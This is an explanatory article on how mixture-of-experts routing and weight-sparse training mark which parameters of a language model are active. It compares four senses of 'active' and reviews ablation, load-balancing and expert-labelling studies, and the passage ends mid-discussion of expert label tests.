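# Mixture-of-experts routing and weight-sparse training as ways to make a neural network's active parameters explicit

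## What it means for a parameter to be active on an input

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers, which then stay fixed for every new input. Large language models, which predict the next word or word fragment of a text, can have many billions of them. The weights are unlikely to all matter equally to every prediction. For example, those that help a model close a bracket in code probably do little when it continues a recipe. But in an ordinary, *dense* model, almost every weight is nonzero and is used in every prediction, and nothing marks which ones made a difference.

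Two designs at least partly mark which parameters are active on an input. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small learned map called the router picks a few blocks of weights, the experts, for each word fragment, and the other blocks do not run. In a weight-sparse model, training forces most weights to exactly zero, so only the few that remain could matter. Both designs interest researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs, because they might provide a short list of the parameters behind a given output. A third approach, parameter decomposition, looks for such a list in a dense model after training. Whether any of these lists is right depends on what "active" means, and the word has at least four meanings, which give different lists even in a tiny example.

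### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each token, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how each layer takes the stream as input and adds its result back in, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers so far have added. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score for every possible next token, and the scores into probabilities.

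The layers do their work with weight matrices, rectangular grids of weights. Multiplying a vector by a matrix gives a new vector, each entry of which is a weighted sum of the old entries. Attention layers move information between tokens. Each consists of several attention heads, and a head computes how much the current token should take from each earlier one, then adds a transformed copy of what it took to the current token's stream. Feed-forward layers treat each token separately, and these are the layers that a mixture-of-experts model divides into experts. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the feed-forward layer in a form that will be useful here:

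FFN(x) = Σᵤ nᵤ · w_outᵤ, with nᵤ = g(x · w_inᵤ)

Here x is the residual stream, w_inᵤ is a column of the layer's first weight matrix, and w_outᵤ is a row of its second. The function g is a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each value nᵤ is a *neuron* and measures how well the stream matches a pattern. The layer's output is the sum of the rows w_outᵤ, each multiplied by its neuron's value, so a weight in the second matrix affects the output only through that product.

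### Why a dense model hides the weights that matter

If every neuron responded to a single recognisable concept, one could see which neurons had large values on an input and follow their weights. Some neurons in image models are *monosemantic* in this way, but Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) report in *Toy Models of Superposition* that such neurons seem rare in large language models. Most neurons there are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts.

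The proposed explanation is *superposition*, in which the network stores more features (properties of the input, such as "is written in French") than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, it gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. High dimensions leave far more room for superposition, because a space of n dimensions holds only n perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. The drawback is interference, since when one feature is present, all those that overlap with it appear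 faintly present too. Rare features seldom occur together, so the extra features are often worth the interference. These were toy networks trained on artificial data, and Elhage and colleagues are unsure how far the results carry over to real ones.

Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a rotation can also produce them. If two features in two dimensions are perpendicular to each other but turned 45 degrees from the neurons, both neurons respond to both features, although the feature directions do not overlap. The survey therefore defines superposition by the feature directions, which must overlap while some decoder can still recover each feature's value to a stated accuracy.

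Polysemantic neurons and superposition both make it hard to find the weights behind an output. A weight attached to a polysemantic neuron helps handle several features, so its size is a poor guide to its role in any one of them. Superposition also causes interference, which gives many neurons small activations unrelated to the output. Finding out which weights matter therefore requires intervening on the network.

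### Removing a part and measuring the change

The usual intervention is ablation, in which researchers remove part of the model, run it again and compare the results. Two measures of the difference appear throughout this literature.

- *Cross-entropy loss* scores the model against the token that really came next. It is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token, averaged over many positions. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 costs 0.11 and a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69 (the unit is the nat).
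- *KL divergence* compares two predictions with each other. If the original model gives token t the probability p(t) and the ablated model gives it q(t), the divergence is Σ p(t) log(p(t)/q(t)), summed over all tokens. It is zero only when the two predictions are identical.

Cross-entropy and KL divergence can give different results when used to measure an ablation's effect. Suppose the original model gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the ablated model gives them 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and the first token is correct. The cross-entropy is unchanged, but the KL divergence is about 0.04 nats. Cross-entropy can also fall after an ablation, if the ablated part was lowering the probability of the correct token.

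In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) apply both measures to single weights. They run a model over a body of text twice, once intact and once with one weight set to zero. The KL divergence at each position shows where the weight matters, and the change in average cross-entropy measures its overall importance.

For larger parts, such as a neuron or an attention head, researchers have to choose what replaces the part's output. *Zero ablation* substitutes zero. *Mean ablation* substitutes the part's average output over some set of reference texts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) observes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for the model. If a head's output is never near zero, zeroing it gives later layers inputs unlike any they received in training. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific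 Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that zero ablation requires keeping more components to preserve good performance.

Zeroing a channel can raise the loss much more than fixing it at a constant. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) found an attention channel in a weight-sparse model that had nearly the same value everywhere. Fixing it at a constant raised the loss by 0.000026 nats per token, while zeroing it raised the loss by 0.000147, so most of the increase from zeroing came from removing the constant value.

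### Four senses of "active"

With these tools the four senses can be stated exactly. On a given input, a weight is

- *nonzero* if its value is not zero;
- *executed* if it sits in a block that runs on this input;
- *contributing* if its term in the sum, the weight times the value it multiplies, is not zero;
- *necessary* if the output changes when someone removes the weight, that is, sets it to zero.

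Consider six weights that feed a single output. The output is the sum of their terms.

| Weight | Value | Neuron's value | Term | Nonzero | Executed | Contributing | Necessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 0 | no | yes | no | no |
| B | 1.5 | not computed (expert not selected) | none | yes | no | no | no |
| C | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | yes | yes | no | no |
| D | 3 | 1 | +3 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
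| E | −1.5 | 2 | −3 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| F | 0.5 | 4 | +2 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The output is 2. Five of the weights are nonzero, four of those are executed, and three contribute.

Each of these gaps occurs in real models. A mixture-of-experts model leaves most of its experts idle on any token, but almost all its weights are nonzero, so Gao and colleagues class such models as weight-dense. On the gap between executed and contributing, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) warn in *The Expert Strikes Back* that selection by the router only gives an expert the opportunity to process a token, since its output may still be close to zero. To find texts on which an expert contributes substantially, they rank texts by the length of the vector the expert adds to the residual stream. Weight C is the same problem at the level of a single weight. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq,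 Braun and colleagues (2026) give two examples of unused parameters, those of a ReLU neuron at zero and weights that respond only to directions absent from the current input. The line is less sharp in practice than in the table, because many recent models replace ReLU with smoother functions that are almost never exactly zero. Nearly every executed weight therefore contributes a little, and one has to set a threshold.

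Weights D and E cancel each other, so removing both leaves the output at 2. Removing only D gives −1, and removing only E gives 5. The smallest set of weights that suffices for the right output is therefore F by itself, but D, E and F are each necessary when the other weights are kept. Either set could be called the active set.

Bushnaq and colleagues choose the larger set. They require that the unimportant parts can be removed in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the output, so D and E both count as important even though together they have no effect on this output. The smallest sufficient set accounts for the output on one input, but such sets cannot be reliably combined into a description of the model. Suppose that on a second input E's neuron is at zero and all else is unchanged, so the output is 5 and the smallest sufficient set is D and F. Merging this set with the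 smallest set for the first input gives D and F, which produce 5 on the first input, where the model produces 2. If the first set had been D, E and F, the merged set would have given the right output on both inputs.

Cancellation also seems to happen in trained networks. Elhage and colleagues (2021) found hints that some neurons and attention heads clear space in the residual stream by adding the negative of what earlier layers put there.

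The opposite case is redundancy, where either of two parts is enough to do the same job. The output changes only if both are removed, so neither would count as necessary in a test of one weight at a time. Something similar happens when later layers compensate for a missing part, which Ferrando and colleagues discuss as self-repair. When parts are redundant, there may be no unique smallest set.

Whether a parameter is "necessary" also depends on how it is removed. Suppose F's neuron averages 3 over the reference texts. Mean-ablating it lowers the output from 2 to 1.5, while deleting F lowers it to 0. If C's neuron averages 1, mean-ablating that neuron raises the output to 2.8, although C had contributed nothing. Bushnaq and colleagues count it as an advantage of ablating parameters that it doesn't require choosing a baseline such as the mean. That seems right, but deleting a weight also deletes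 its usual contribution, so later layers can still receive unusual inputs.

Finally, some weights are more necessary than others. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested four models, two of them weight-sparse, and found that deleting one nonzero weight changed average cross-entropy by anywhere from more than 0.001 to less than 0.000001. The low end is at the noise floor of the measurement. Many weights that sparse training leaves nonzero therefore have no detectable effect on average cross-entropy, though they could still matter on a few rare inputs.

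### The argument for a built-in answer

Routing makes explicit which parameters are active in the sense of being executed for each token, because the choice of experts varies with the input. Weight sparsity makes explicit which parameters are active in the sense of being nonzero, and these are the same for every input.

Neither design directly marks the contributing or the necessary weights. The case for treating them as a route to understanding a model needs more than the list itself, and it can be put as three premises:

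1. One can read off from the architecture which parameters the model uses on an input.
2. Those parameters are the ones that matter to the output.
3. The parameters on the list, taken together, have a function that people can state.

Premise 1 is close to true by construction if "uses" means only that a parameter is executed or nonzero. With routing, an expert that does not run on the current token may have run on an earlier one, and attention can carry its result forward, so the list of active experts for a whole prediction can be longer than the list for its last token.

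Premise 2 contains two claims. The first, that nothing off the list matters, is safe, because a zero weight or a block that never ran cannot have affected the output. The second, that everything on the list matters, is much stronger, and the six weights are a counterexample. A router's list leaves out only B and a list of nonzero weights leaves out only A, so both include C, which does not matter. How badly the second claim fails in trained models is an empirical question. A list can be right about everything it excludes and still be far too long to be useful.

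Premise 3 could fail even if the list were perfect, because nobody may be able to describe what a correct set of weights does. Researchers differ on how close the premise is to being met. Herbst and colleagues conclude that mixture-of-experts models are "inherently interpretable at the expert level", though they do not claim that experts are entirely monosemantic. Gao and colleagues are more cautious about weight sparsity. In their models, especially on the more complex tasks, a concept is often still spread across several neurons or channels that also have other functions.

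## How a router chooses which parameters run

Each expert in a mixture-of-experts layer is a feed-forward network. Dividing work among networks in this way goes back to 1991, when Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton trained several networks together with a gating network that learned how much weight to give each one on each input. *Rethinking Routing Exploration in Modern Mixture-of-Experts* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) traces the modern form to a 2017 paper by Noam Shazeer and colleagues, whose layer ran only the experts with the highest scores. This let a model have many more parameters with little extra computation per token. That is still the main reason developers use the design, and any gain in interpretability is a side effect.

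### From a token's vector to a few experts

The layer handles each token separately. Let x be the token's vector as it enters the layer, N the number of experts and k the number that will run.

1. The router computes a score for every expert, sᵢ = rᵢ · x, where rᵢ is a learned vector as long as x. Some models add a constant to each score.
2. The router selects the k experts with the highest scores. The others do not run.
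3. The softmax function turns scores into positive weights, gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ).
4. Each selected expert computes an output Eᵢ(x), and the layer adds the weighted sum Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x) to the residual stream.

Since the scores are linear in x, tokens with similar vectors get similar scores and tend to go to the same experts.

Models differ in which experts the sum in step 3 covers. Suppose four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and k is 2. A softmax over all four gives the two selected experts weights of 0.64 and 0.24, and the remaining 0.12 goes unused. A softmax over only the selected two gives them weights of 0.73 and 0.27. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) applies the softmax to only the selected experts in Mixtral 8x7B. *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) applies it to all the experts in OLMoE-1B-7B, so a higher score for an unselected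 expert slightly changes the output by reducing the selected experts' weights.

A trained model depends heavily on the rule that sets its experts' weights. *Matching the Training-Time Weight Rule in Inference-Time Expert Deactivation* (2026) reports what happens when OLMoE runs four experts per token instead of its usual eight. Perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy (lower is better), rose from 10.89 to 15.28 under the weight rule used in training, and to 27,852 when the four weights were rescaled to sum to one. Both versions selected the same number of experts in the same way. Explaining a layer's output therefore requires the experts' weights as well as a list of which experts ran.

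### Why the router needs load balancing

Without a countermeasure, a router tends to send nearly all tokens to a few experts. Each token trains only the experts selected for it, so an expert with a small early advantage gets more training, improves, and attracts still more tokens. Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model without a countermeasure and found that its first layer initially sent every token to a single expert. A second expert later received some of the tokens, but the other experts stayed almost unused.

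The usual remedy is an extra term in the training loss:

L = N · Σᵢ fᵢ Pᵢ

Here fᵢ is the fraction of tokens in a batch that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives that expert. With eight experts and one selection per token, the term equals 1 when the router spreads tokens and probability evenly, and approaches 8 when it confidently sends every token to the same expert. The term pushes down hardest on the probabilities of the busiest experts. OLMoE's training multiplied the term by 0.01 and added it to the cross-entropy.

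Another method adds a number to each expert's score, lowering that number when the expert is overloaded and raising it when the expert is idle. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes short trial runs in which expert utilization with this method was similar to or slightly better than with the loss term.

Load balancing makes the router's choices harder to interpret, since a token may go to an expert partly because other experts were already heavily loaded. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) point out that a small batch contains text on few topics, so a load-balancing penalty computed on it pushes tokens from the same topic towards different experts. *Sigma-MoE-Tiny Technical Report* (2025) recommends computing the balance over the whole training batch, which should leave experts freer to specialise. Alibaba's Qwen group lists the same method for its Qwen3 mixture-of-experts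 models.

### Many small experts, and some that always run

Newer designs have many small experts per layer instead of the few large ones in early designs. Halving the size of each expert while doubling both the number of experts, N, and the number selected, k, leaves the parameter count and the computation unchanged, but it greatly increases the number of possible selections, N! / (k! (N − k)!). For example, going from 2 experts out of 8 to 4 out of 16 increases the number of possible selections from 28 to 1,820.

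Muennighoff and colleagues tested whether the extra flexibility helps. Running four of 32 smaller experts instead of one of 8 improved results on two standard benchmarks by around 10%, and running eight of 64 added another 1–2%. Some models now have many more experts. *Reproducible Evaluation of MoE Expert Caching* (2026) uses a specification for a frontier-scale model that runs 16 of 896 routed experts per token in each layer, which allows about 7 × 10³³ possible selections per layer.

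Some models also have *shared experts*, which run on every token regardless of the router's scores. They are meant to hold common knowledge so the routed experts do not each have to learn it. It is unclear whether they improve quality. Muennighoff and colleagues found that a shared expert made their model slightly worse, and Mellum 2's developers saw no measurable gain.

Shared experts make the router's list less informative. Li and colleagues trained small models with 66 experts per layer, including one version in which two of the experts were shared, and zeroed the output of each expert in turn. Removing a shared expert raised perplexity far more than removing a routed one. The most important experts in such a model are the same for every token, and the router's choices do not reveal them.

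### How much of the model runs on each token

Mixtral uses about 28% of its parameters for each token, a share that can be calculated from its published dimensions. Each expert has three matrices of 4,096 × 14,336 weights, or 176 million weights. There are 8 experts in each of 32 layers, so the experts hold 45.1 billion weights, and the two that run in each layer account for 11.3 billion. Everything else, mostly attention and embeddings (the tables that convert tokens to vectors and vectors back to token scores), adds about 1.6 billion. A token therefore uses 12.9 of 46.7 billion parameters. This share is slightly higher than the 25% of experts that run because the weights outside the experts always run.

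OLMoE's experts are much smaller, at 6.3 million weights each. Eight run in each of the 16 layers, for a total of 805 million weights, and *Efficiently Editing Mixture-of-Experts Models with Compressed Experts* (2025) puts the parameters outside the experts at about 475 million. Together, these are 1.28 billion executed parameters out of 6.9 billion.

Qwen reports that Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30.5 billion parameters, of which 3.3 billion run on each token. Since one-sixteenth of the expert weights run on each token, these totals imply that about 29 billion weights are in the experts and 1.5 billion are outside them.

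| | Mixtral 8x7B | OLMoE-1B-7B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts selected per layer | 2 of 8 | 8 of 64 | 8 of 128 |
| Layers | 32 | 16 | 48 |
| Parameters executed per token | 12.9 billion | 1.28 billion | 3.3 billion |
| Share of all parameters | 28% | 18.5% | 11% |
| Part of the executed parameters that always runs | 12% | 37% | 45% |
| Possible selections per layer | 28 | 4,426,165,368 | about 1.43 trillion |

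Herbst and colleagues call the ratio k/N the *routing sparsity*, and a smaller ratio means sparser routing. Among these three models, those with sparser routing execute a smaller share of their parameters, but the weights that always run make up more of that share. These weights include the attention layers, the embeddings, the router and any shared experts, though none of the three models has shared experts. Routing gives no information about which of these weights matter on a given token, so almost half of the parameters executed in Qwen3-30B-A3B are no easier to narrow down than those of a dense model.

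The imbalance may be even larger in the 896-expert specification, where the selected experts take up about 24 GiB per token and all weights outside the routed experts take up roughly 107 GiB. These are sizes in memory, so they would overstate the always-on share of parameters if the model stores the weights outside the routed experts at higher precision.

### From selected to contributing

Selection does not guarantee a contribution, and neither does a large router weight, because the expert's own output may be short. Herbst and colleagues therefore measure an expert's contribution on a token as

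gᵢ(x) · ‖Eᵢ(x)‖

where the bars stand for the length of the vector. An expert with a weight of 0.5 and an output of length 0.1 contributes 0.05. One with a weight of only 0.1 and an output of length 2 contributes 0.2, four times as much.

Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, measured how far a layer's output moves when they set one selected expert's output to zero. If the other weights stay fixed, this is the same quantity. In OLMoE it averaged 0.004 in the first layer and 0.170 in the last, though comparing layers properly would also require the length of the stream that each expert adds to. The router's weight is a fair but imperfect guide to an expert's contribution. In Qwen1.5-MoE, an older Qwen model, experts with larger router weights tended to move the output further, with rank correlations between 0.56 and 0.74 in the five layers tested.

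However, the length of an expert's output doesn't capture its direction, so ablation is needed to find out whether two experts cancel each other or whether later layers use what an expert adds.

### Removing selected experts

Engmann and colleagues did this token by token in OLMoE. At each of 500 positions in a set of Wikipedia articles, they removed the selected experts with the highest router weights from one layer and recorded the change in next-token cross-entropy. The table gives the average increase in nats for four of the six layers they tested.

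| Experts removed (of 8) | Layer 0 | Layer 7 | Layer 9 | Layer 15 (last) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.082 |
| 2 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.060 | 0.155 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.022 | 0.073 | 0.290 |
| 7 | 0.028 | 0.020 | 0.083 | 0.431 |

Outside the last layer, removing most of the selected experts has little effect on the model's predictions. Even in layer 9, removing seven of the eight lowers the probability of the correct token by only about 8% (geometric mean), compared with 35% in the last layer.

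The increases behind these averages are very uneven. With seven experts removed, the median increase in loss stayed below 0.02 nats in every layer tested, including the last. But at the worst 5% of positions in the last layer, the loss rose by at least 2.6 nats, which divides the probability of the correct token by about 14 or more. The router selects eight experts in a layer for every token, even though nearly all of them are unnecessary on most tokens and matter a great deal only on a few.

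The router's weights do not reliably show which of the eight selected experts matter most. Engmann and colleagues compared removing the selected expert with the highest weight to removing the one with the lowest, at 200 positions per layer in five layers of each of three models. Removing the highest-weighted expert did reliably more damage in only one of the 15 layers, the last layer of OLMoE, and the effect there was small (0.23 standard deviations). With 200 positions per layer, the test could have missed weak effects in the other layers, but it would have detected a strong relationship.

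Each of these removals affected only one layer at a time, so the other layers could compensate. The damage grows when every layer loses experts at once. In the OLMoE experiment with fewer experts per token, keeping the top four in every layer raised the loss by 0.34 nats, and keeping the top two raised it by 1.63. Running 16 experts per token gave a perplexity of 10.75, almost the same as with the usual eight, but running all 64 raised it to 34.44. Running an unselected expert could do harm, so leaving it out is part of how the model works.

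### Swapping and randomising them

Another way to test whether the chosen experts are necessary is to replace them with a different set of the same size, since removal leaves the layer with fewer experts than it had in training. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, using correct solutions that the models had written to mathematics problems. For each token, they drew 32 alternative sets from the router's 32 highest-scoring experts and compared the probability of the solution's next token under each alternative with its probability under the router's own set.

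In the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the choice of experts hardly mattered for 79% of tokens, because the alternative sets gave those tokens an average probability above 90%. The router's set gave them an average probability of 99.6%, and the best of the 33 sets gave them 99.8%.

On the 7% of tokens where the alternatives gave the next token an average probability of 0.5 or less, the router's set gave it 40% and the best set gave it 61%. Part of this gap comes from picking the best of 33 sets after seeing the answer, so the router's rank among the sets is more informative. Its set ranked in the top ten on 37% of these hard tokens, barely better than the 30% expected from a random pick. OLMoE's router did better, at 59%. Yoon and colleagues attribute the weakness to training, which computes the loss only for the set that ran, so the model gets no direct signal that another set would have predicted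 the token better.

Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *UniPool*, went further and replaced the router with uniformly random selection, one layer at a time, in the deeper half of three models. Averaged over those layers, accuracy on five tasks fell by 1.6 points in Qwen1.5-MoE, 1.2 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 1.0 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. A single layer can apparently lose its router with little effect on the final answers, although accuracy is a coarse measure and the average could hide a sensitive layer like the last one in OLMoE.

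This does not mean that the experts are interchangeable. *Self-Routing* (2026) compares several routing methods during training and concludes from the runs with random routing that the assignment of tokens to experts is not arbitrary. Permanently removing experts also does far more damage than removing them at one token. In *What We Keep of What We Forget* (2026), which replaced the removed experts' outputs with a constant, OLMoE's perplexity per word rose from 8.31 to 14.64 with a quarter of the experts removed, to 51.65 with half removed, and to 1,434 with three-quarters removed.

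The choice of which experts to remove can also matter greatly. In the deactivation experiments, disabling half the experts of another model, Granite-3B, gave a perplexity of 113 when activation statistics guided the choice, and between 11,428 and 93,759 for three random choices. This seems to conflict with Engmann and colleagues' finding that no such statistic reliably predicted the damage from removing an expert at a single token. The likely explanation is that permanent removal affects every layer at once and also affects the rare tokens on which an expert is crucial, even if that expert is unnecessary on most of the tokens it processes.

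Importance also varies within an expert. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) ranks the neurons inside routed experts by their importance to a subject area. Zeroing the top 10% for an area reduced code and mathematics scores to nearly zero, while zeroing a random 10% lowered task scores by at most 16 points. The router can only select or omit whole experts, so its choices cannot separate the neurons that matter from the many others in the same expert.

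## Whether each expert has one describable job

Knowing which experts ran on a token explains more if each expert has a job people can describe. The earliest studies looked for such jobs by counting how often the router selected each expert on different kinds of text, and reached opposite conclusions.

### Topics or tokens

Jiang and colleagues checked whether Mixtral's experts specialised by subject. They recorded how often the router chose each expert on different labelled parts of the Pile, a public collection of text that includes arXiv papers and computer code. In all three layers they examined, the choices were nearly the same for arXiv papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers, and differed slightly only for a set of synthetic mathematics problems. The patterns they found concerned the form of the text. For example, indentation in code always went to the same experts, and neighbouring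 tokens often shared one. In the middle layer, the top-ranked expert stayed the same from one token to the next 24–28% of the time, about twice the 12.5% expected by chance.

The paper on OpenMoE, another open model from 2024, also concludes that routing depends more on the token than on the subject. The papers on DeepSeek's models and OLMoE disagree. In OLMoE's first layer, one expert received nearly all the tokens from arXiv papers, whereas uniform routing would have sent it 12.5% of them. The OLMoE paper reports little specialization of this kind in Mixtral. It suggests that Mixtral's experts may have started as copies of a dense model's layers, which would have left them less room to diverge.

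The two views overlap because subjects differ in their vocabulary. In layer 7 of OLMoE, one expert handled mainly religious words and another mainly days of the week and sporting events. Either could count as a specialist in a topic or in a set of tokens.

Counting selections is also imprecise. In *SAE Interprets MoE*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that the analyst chooses the categories in advance, and that a label for a whole document is wrong for many of its tokens. A mathematics problem, for example, may be mostly a story. A selected expert may also contribute little. Later studies have therefore measured what experts compute, or divided the text into much finer pieces.

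### Superposition in a toy mixture of experts

In theory, experts should be easier to interpret than a dense layer. If the router sends different features to different experts, each feature shares space with fewer others, which should reduce the pressure towards superposition. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) tested this in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* by adding a router to the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues.

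Each input x is a list of n features. Every feature is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Expert e compresses the input to m numbers with a matrix Wᵉ and then rebuilds it:

x̂ᵉ = ReLU((Wᵉ)ᵀ Wᵉ x + bᵉ)

A linear router selects k of the E experts, and the model adds up their weighted reconstructions. Training reduces the squared error of this sum. Since m is much smaller than n, an expert has to drop some features or store them in overlapping directions.

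The measure of superposition is the number of features per dimension. In a dense model it is ‖W‖²/m, where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squares of all the matrix's entries. The column of W that belongs to a feature has a length near 1 if the model represents that feature and near 0 if it doesn't, so the sum roughly counts the represented features. A result above 1 indicates superposition. For a mixture of experts the measure becomes an average over the experts:

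(1/k) Σₑ pₑ ‖Wᵉ‖²/m

where pₑ stands for how much the model uses expert e.

The main comparison used 100 features and four models of equal total size. One was dense, with 20 dimensions. The others had 4 experts with 5 dimensions each, 10 experts with 2, and 20 experts with 1. The dense model had the most features per dimension, and this ratio fell towards about one as the number of experts increased.

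Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that sparser routing is associated with less superposition, but their comparison of three mixtures doesn't isolate routing sparsity. The mixtures ran 1 of 4, 2 of 10 and 5 of 20 experts, so the fraction of active experts stayed between 0.2 and 0.25 while the experts became smaller and more numerous. Other experiments kept one expert active and varied the fraction from 1 to 1/3, and the experts mostly showed less superposition as their number grew. But those models had only two or three features, and their total size grew with the number of experts.

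The paper describes pₑ both as the probability that expert e runs and as the expert's average router weight, which adds some doubt about the results for the larger mixtures. The two are equal when one expert runs per input, but when k experts run, the probabilities sum to k and the weights sum to 1. If the calculation used the weights, dividing by k would make superposition look lower in the models that run two and five experts. The four-expert model runs one expert per input, so its difference from the dense model does not depend on which definition was used.

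The mixtures had less superposition, but they all reconstructed their inputs less accurately than the dense model at every level of feature sparsity. The gap shrank as experts were added. The mixtures avoided overlap partly by representing fewer features.

In 100 models with ten experts each and ordinary random starting weights, 387 of the 1,000 experts held exactly one feature free of superposition, 461 held none, and 152 held more than one. The paper also uses "monosemantic" to mean only that features don't overlap, so a single neuron could still respond to several of them. Because all the features were statistically independent, the experiment could not test whether a router would group related features or keep them apart. That question later became the main point of disagreement about real models.

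### Looking for one neuron per concept

Herbst and colleagues looked for a similar effect in real language models, six dense and six with experts. They tested 58 concepts, including parts of speech, positions in LaTeX formulas (such as inside a denominator), elements of code, and simple properties such as containing a digit.

Their method, *k-sparse probing*, asks how few neurons are enough to detect a concept. (This k is a number of neurons, not of selected experts.)

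1. Collect 5,000 tokens, half of which have the concept.
2. Find the k neurons whose average activations differ most between tokens with the concept and tokens without it.
3. Train a simple classifier, the probe, on only those k neurons, using three-quarters of the tokens.
4. Score it on the rest with F1 = 2PR/(P + R). P is precision, the share of the probe's positive answers that are right, and R is recall, the share of the true cases it finds.

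If a probe that uses one neuron does almost as well as one that uses 64, that neuron is more or less dedicated to the concept. If the score rises steadily as the probe uses more neurons, the information is spread over many neurons.

Single neurons in experts often gave nearly the best possible score, while those in dense models did much worse, though the gap narrowed as k grew. Models with sparser routing also scored higher. Mixtral, which runs a quarter of its experts, did better than comparable dense models but noticeably worse than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs one-sixteenth.

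Herbst and colleagues tested whether the mixtures' larger total size could also explain their cleaner neurons. They compared OLMoE with OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same family that has about the same total size but uses roughly seven times as many parameters on each token. OLMoE's neurons still scored clearly higher, which the researchers take as strong evidence that routing matters more than size.

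Two design choices favour the experts, however. First, the study reports only the best result for each concept, which comes from the best layer in a dense model but from the best single expert in any layer of a mixture. OLMo-7B's result is therefore the highest of 32 scores, and OLMoE's is the highest of 1,024 (64 experts in each of 16 layers). OLMoE's will tend to be higher even if the neurons in both models are equally clean on average. OLMoE also has about three times as many feed-forward neurons as OLMo-7B, despite a similar parameter count. The trend with routing sparsity has the same problem, because the best result is chosen from 256 experts in Mixtral and 6,144 in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

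Second, the probe for an expert uses only the tokens that the router sent to that expert. This is reasonable in that an expert's neurons have no effect on other tokens, but it credits the neuron with sorting that the router has partly done. It also shrinks the samples. On average, 625 of the 5,000 tokens reach a given OLMoE expert and about 312 reach a Qwen3 expert, which leaves around 156 and 78 for testing. Scores from small samples vary more, so picking the highest of thousands gives the experts an advantage.

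Filtering can also upset the balance between tokens with and without the concept. If 90% of the tokens that reach an expert have the concept, a probe that always predicts yes gets an F1 of 0.95. A fairer comparison would split the dense model's neurons into as many groups as the mixture has experts and probe each group on an equally small sample. Without that comparison, the results fit the claim that experts have cleaner neurons, but the size of the advantage is uncertain.

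Even a perfect score would show only that the concept has a dedicated neuron somewhere in the model. Most neurons in most experts could still be polysemantic.

### Labelling whole experts

Herbst and colleagues next tried to describe each expert as a whole in a phrase. They labelled every expert in eight layers of OLMoE, three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B and three of Baidu's ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B. For each expert, they searched two million tokens of the Pile, split into 32-token passages, and kept the 40 passages in which the expert's contribution (its router weight times the length of its output vector) peaked highest.

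A language model read 20 of those passages, along with the next tokens that the expert's output promoted most at its peaks, and wrote a description of three to twelve words. In a second call, the model received ten more of the top passages mixed with ten from other experts in the same layer, and judged which ones fitted the description. Accepting every passage would score 0.67. Most experts scored above 0.8, and in Qwen3-30B-A3B many scored above 0.9.

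The descriptions are often very specific. One OLMoE expert in layer 1 completes chemical and biological suffixes such as "-amine" and "-ase". An ERNIE expert continues phrases after "and" or "or", and a Qwen3 expert responds to the administrative geography of Iran. The paper concludes that experts carry out fine-grained tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, and are neither specialists in broad subjects nor simple token detectors.

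One label failed because it was too narrow, and another may have failed because its expert has no single job to describe. The first label said that an OLMoE expert in layer 15 handled verbs of achievement and overcoming, such as "defeat" or "prevail". Every passage the judge accepted was right, but it found only a tenth of the true ones, because the expert also responds to ordinary verbs such as "pull" and "call". This gives an F1 of 0.18. The second label covered abbreviations, because 11 of the 20 passages contained "i.e.". It missed the passages in which the same expert completed "An" to "Answers", added the colon after a drive letter in a file path, or continued a web address.

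To test whether the labels predict what experts do on new text, Herbst and colleagues picked ten random experts from each of layers 4, 9 and 14 of OLMoE. A language model wrote 20 test cases per expert from the label alone. Each test case had a trigger word, on which the expert should run, and a target word, whose score the expert should raise. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is the second "the" and the target is "room". The researchers ranked all 64 experts in the layer by how much each one's output directly added to the target's score.

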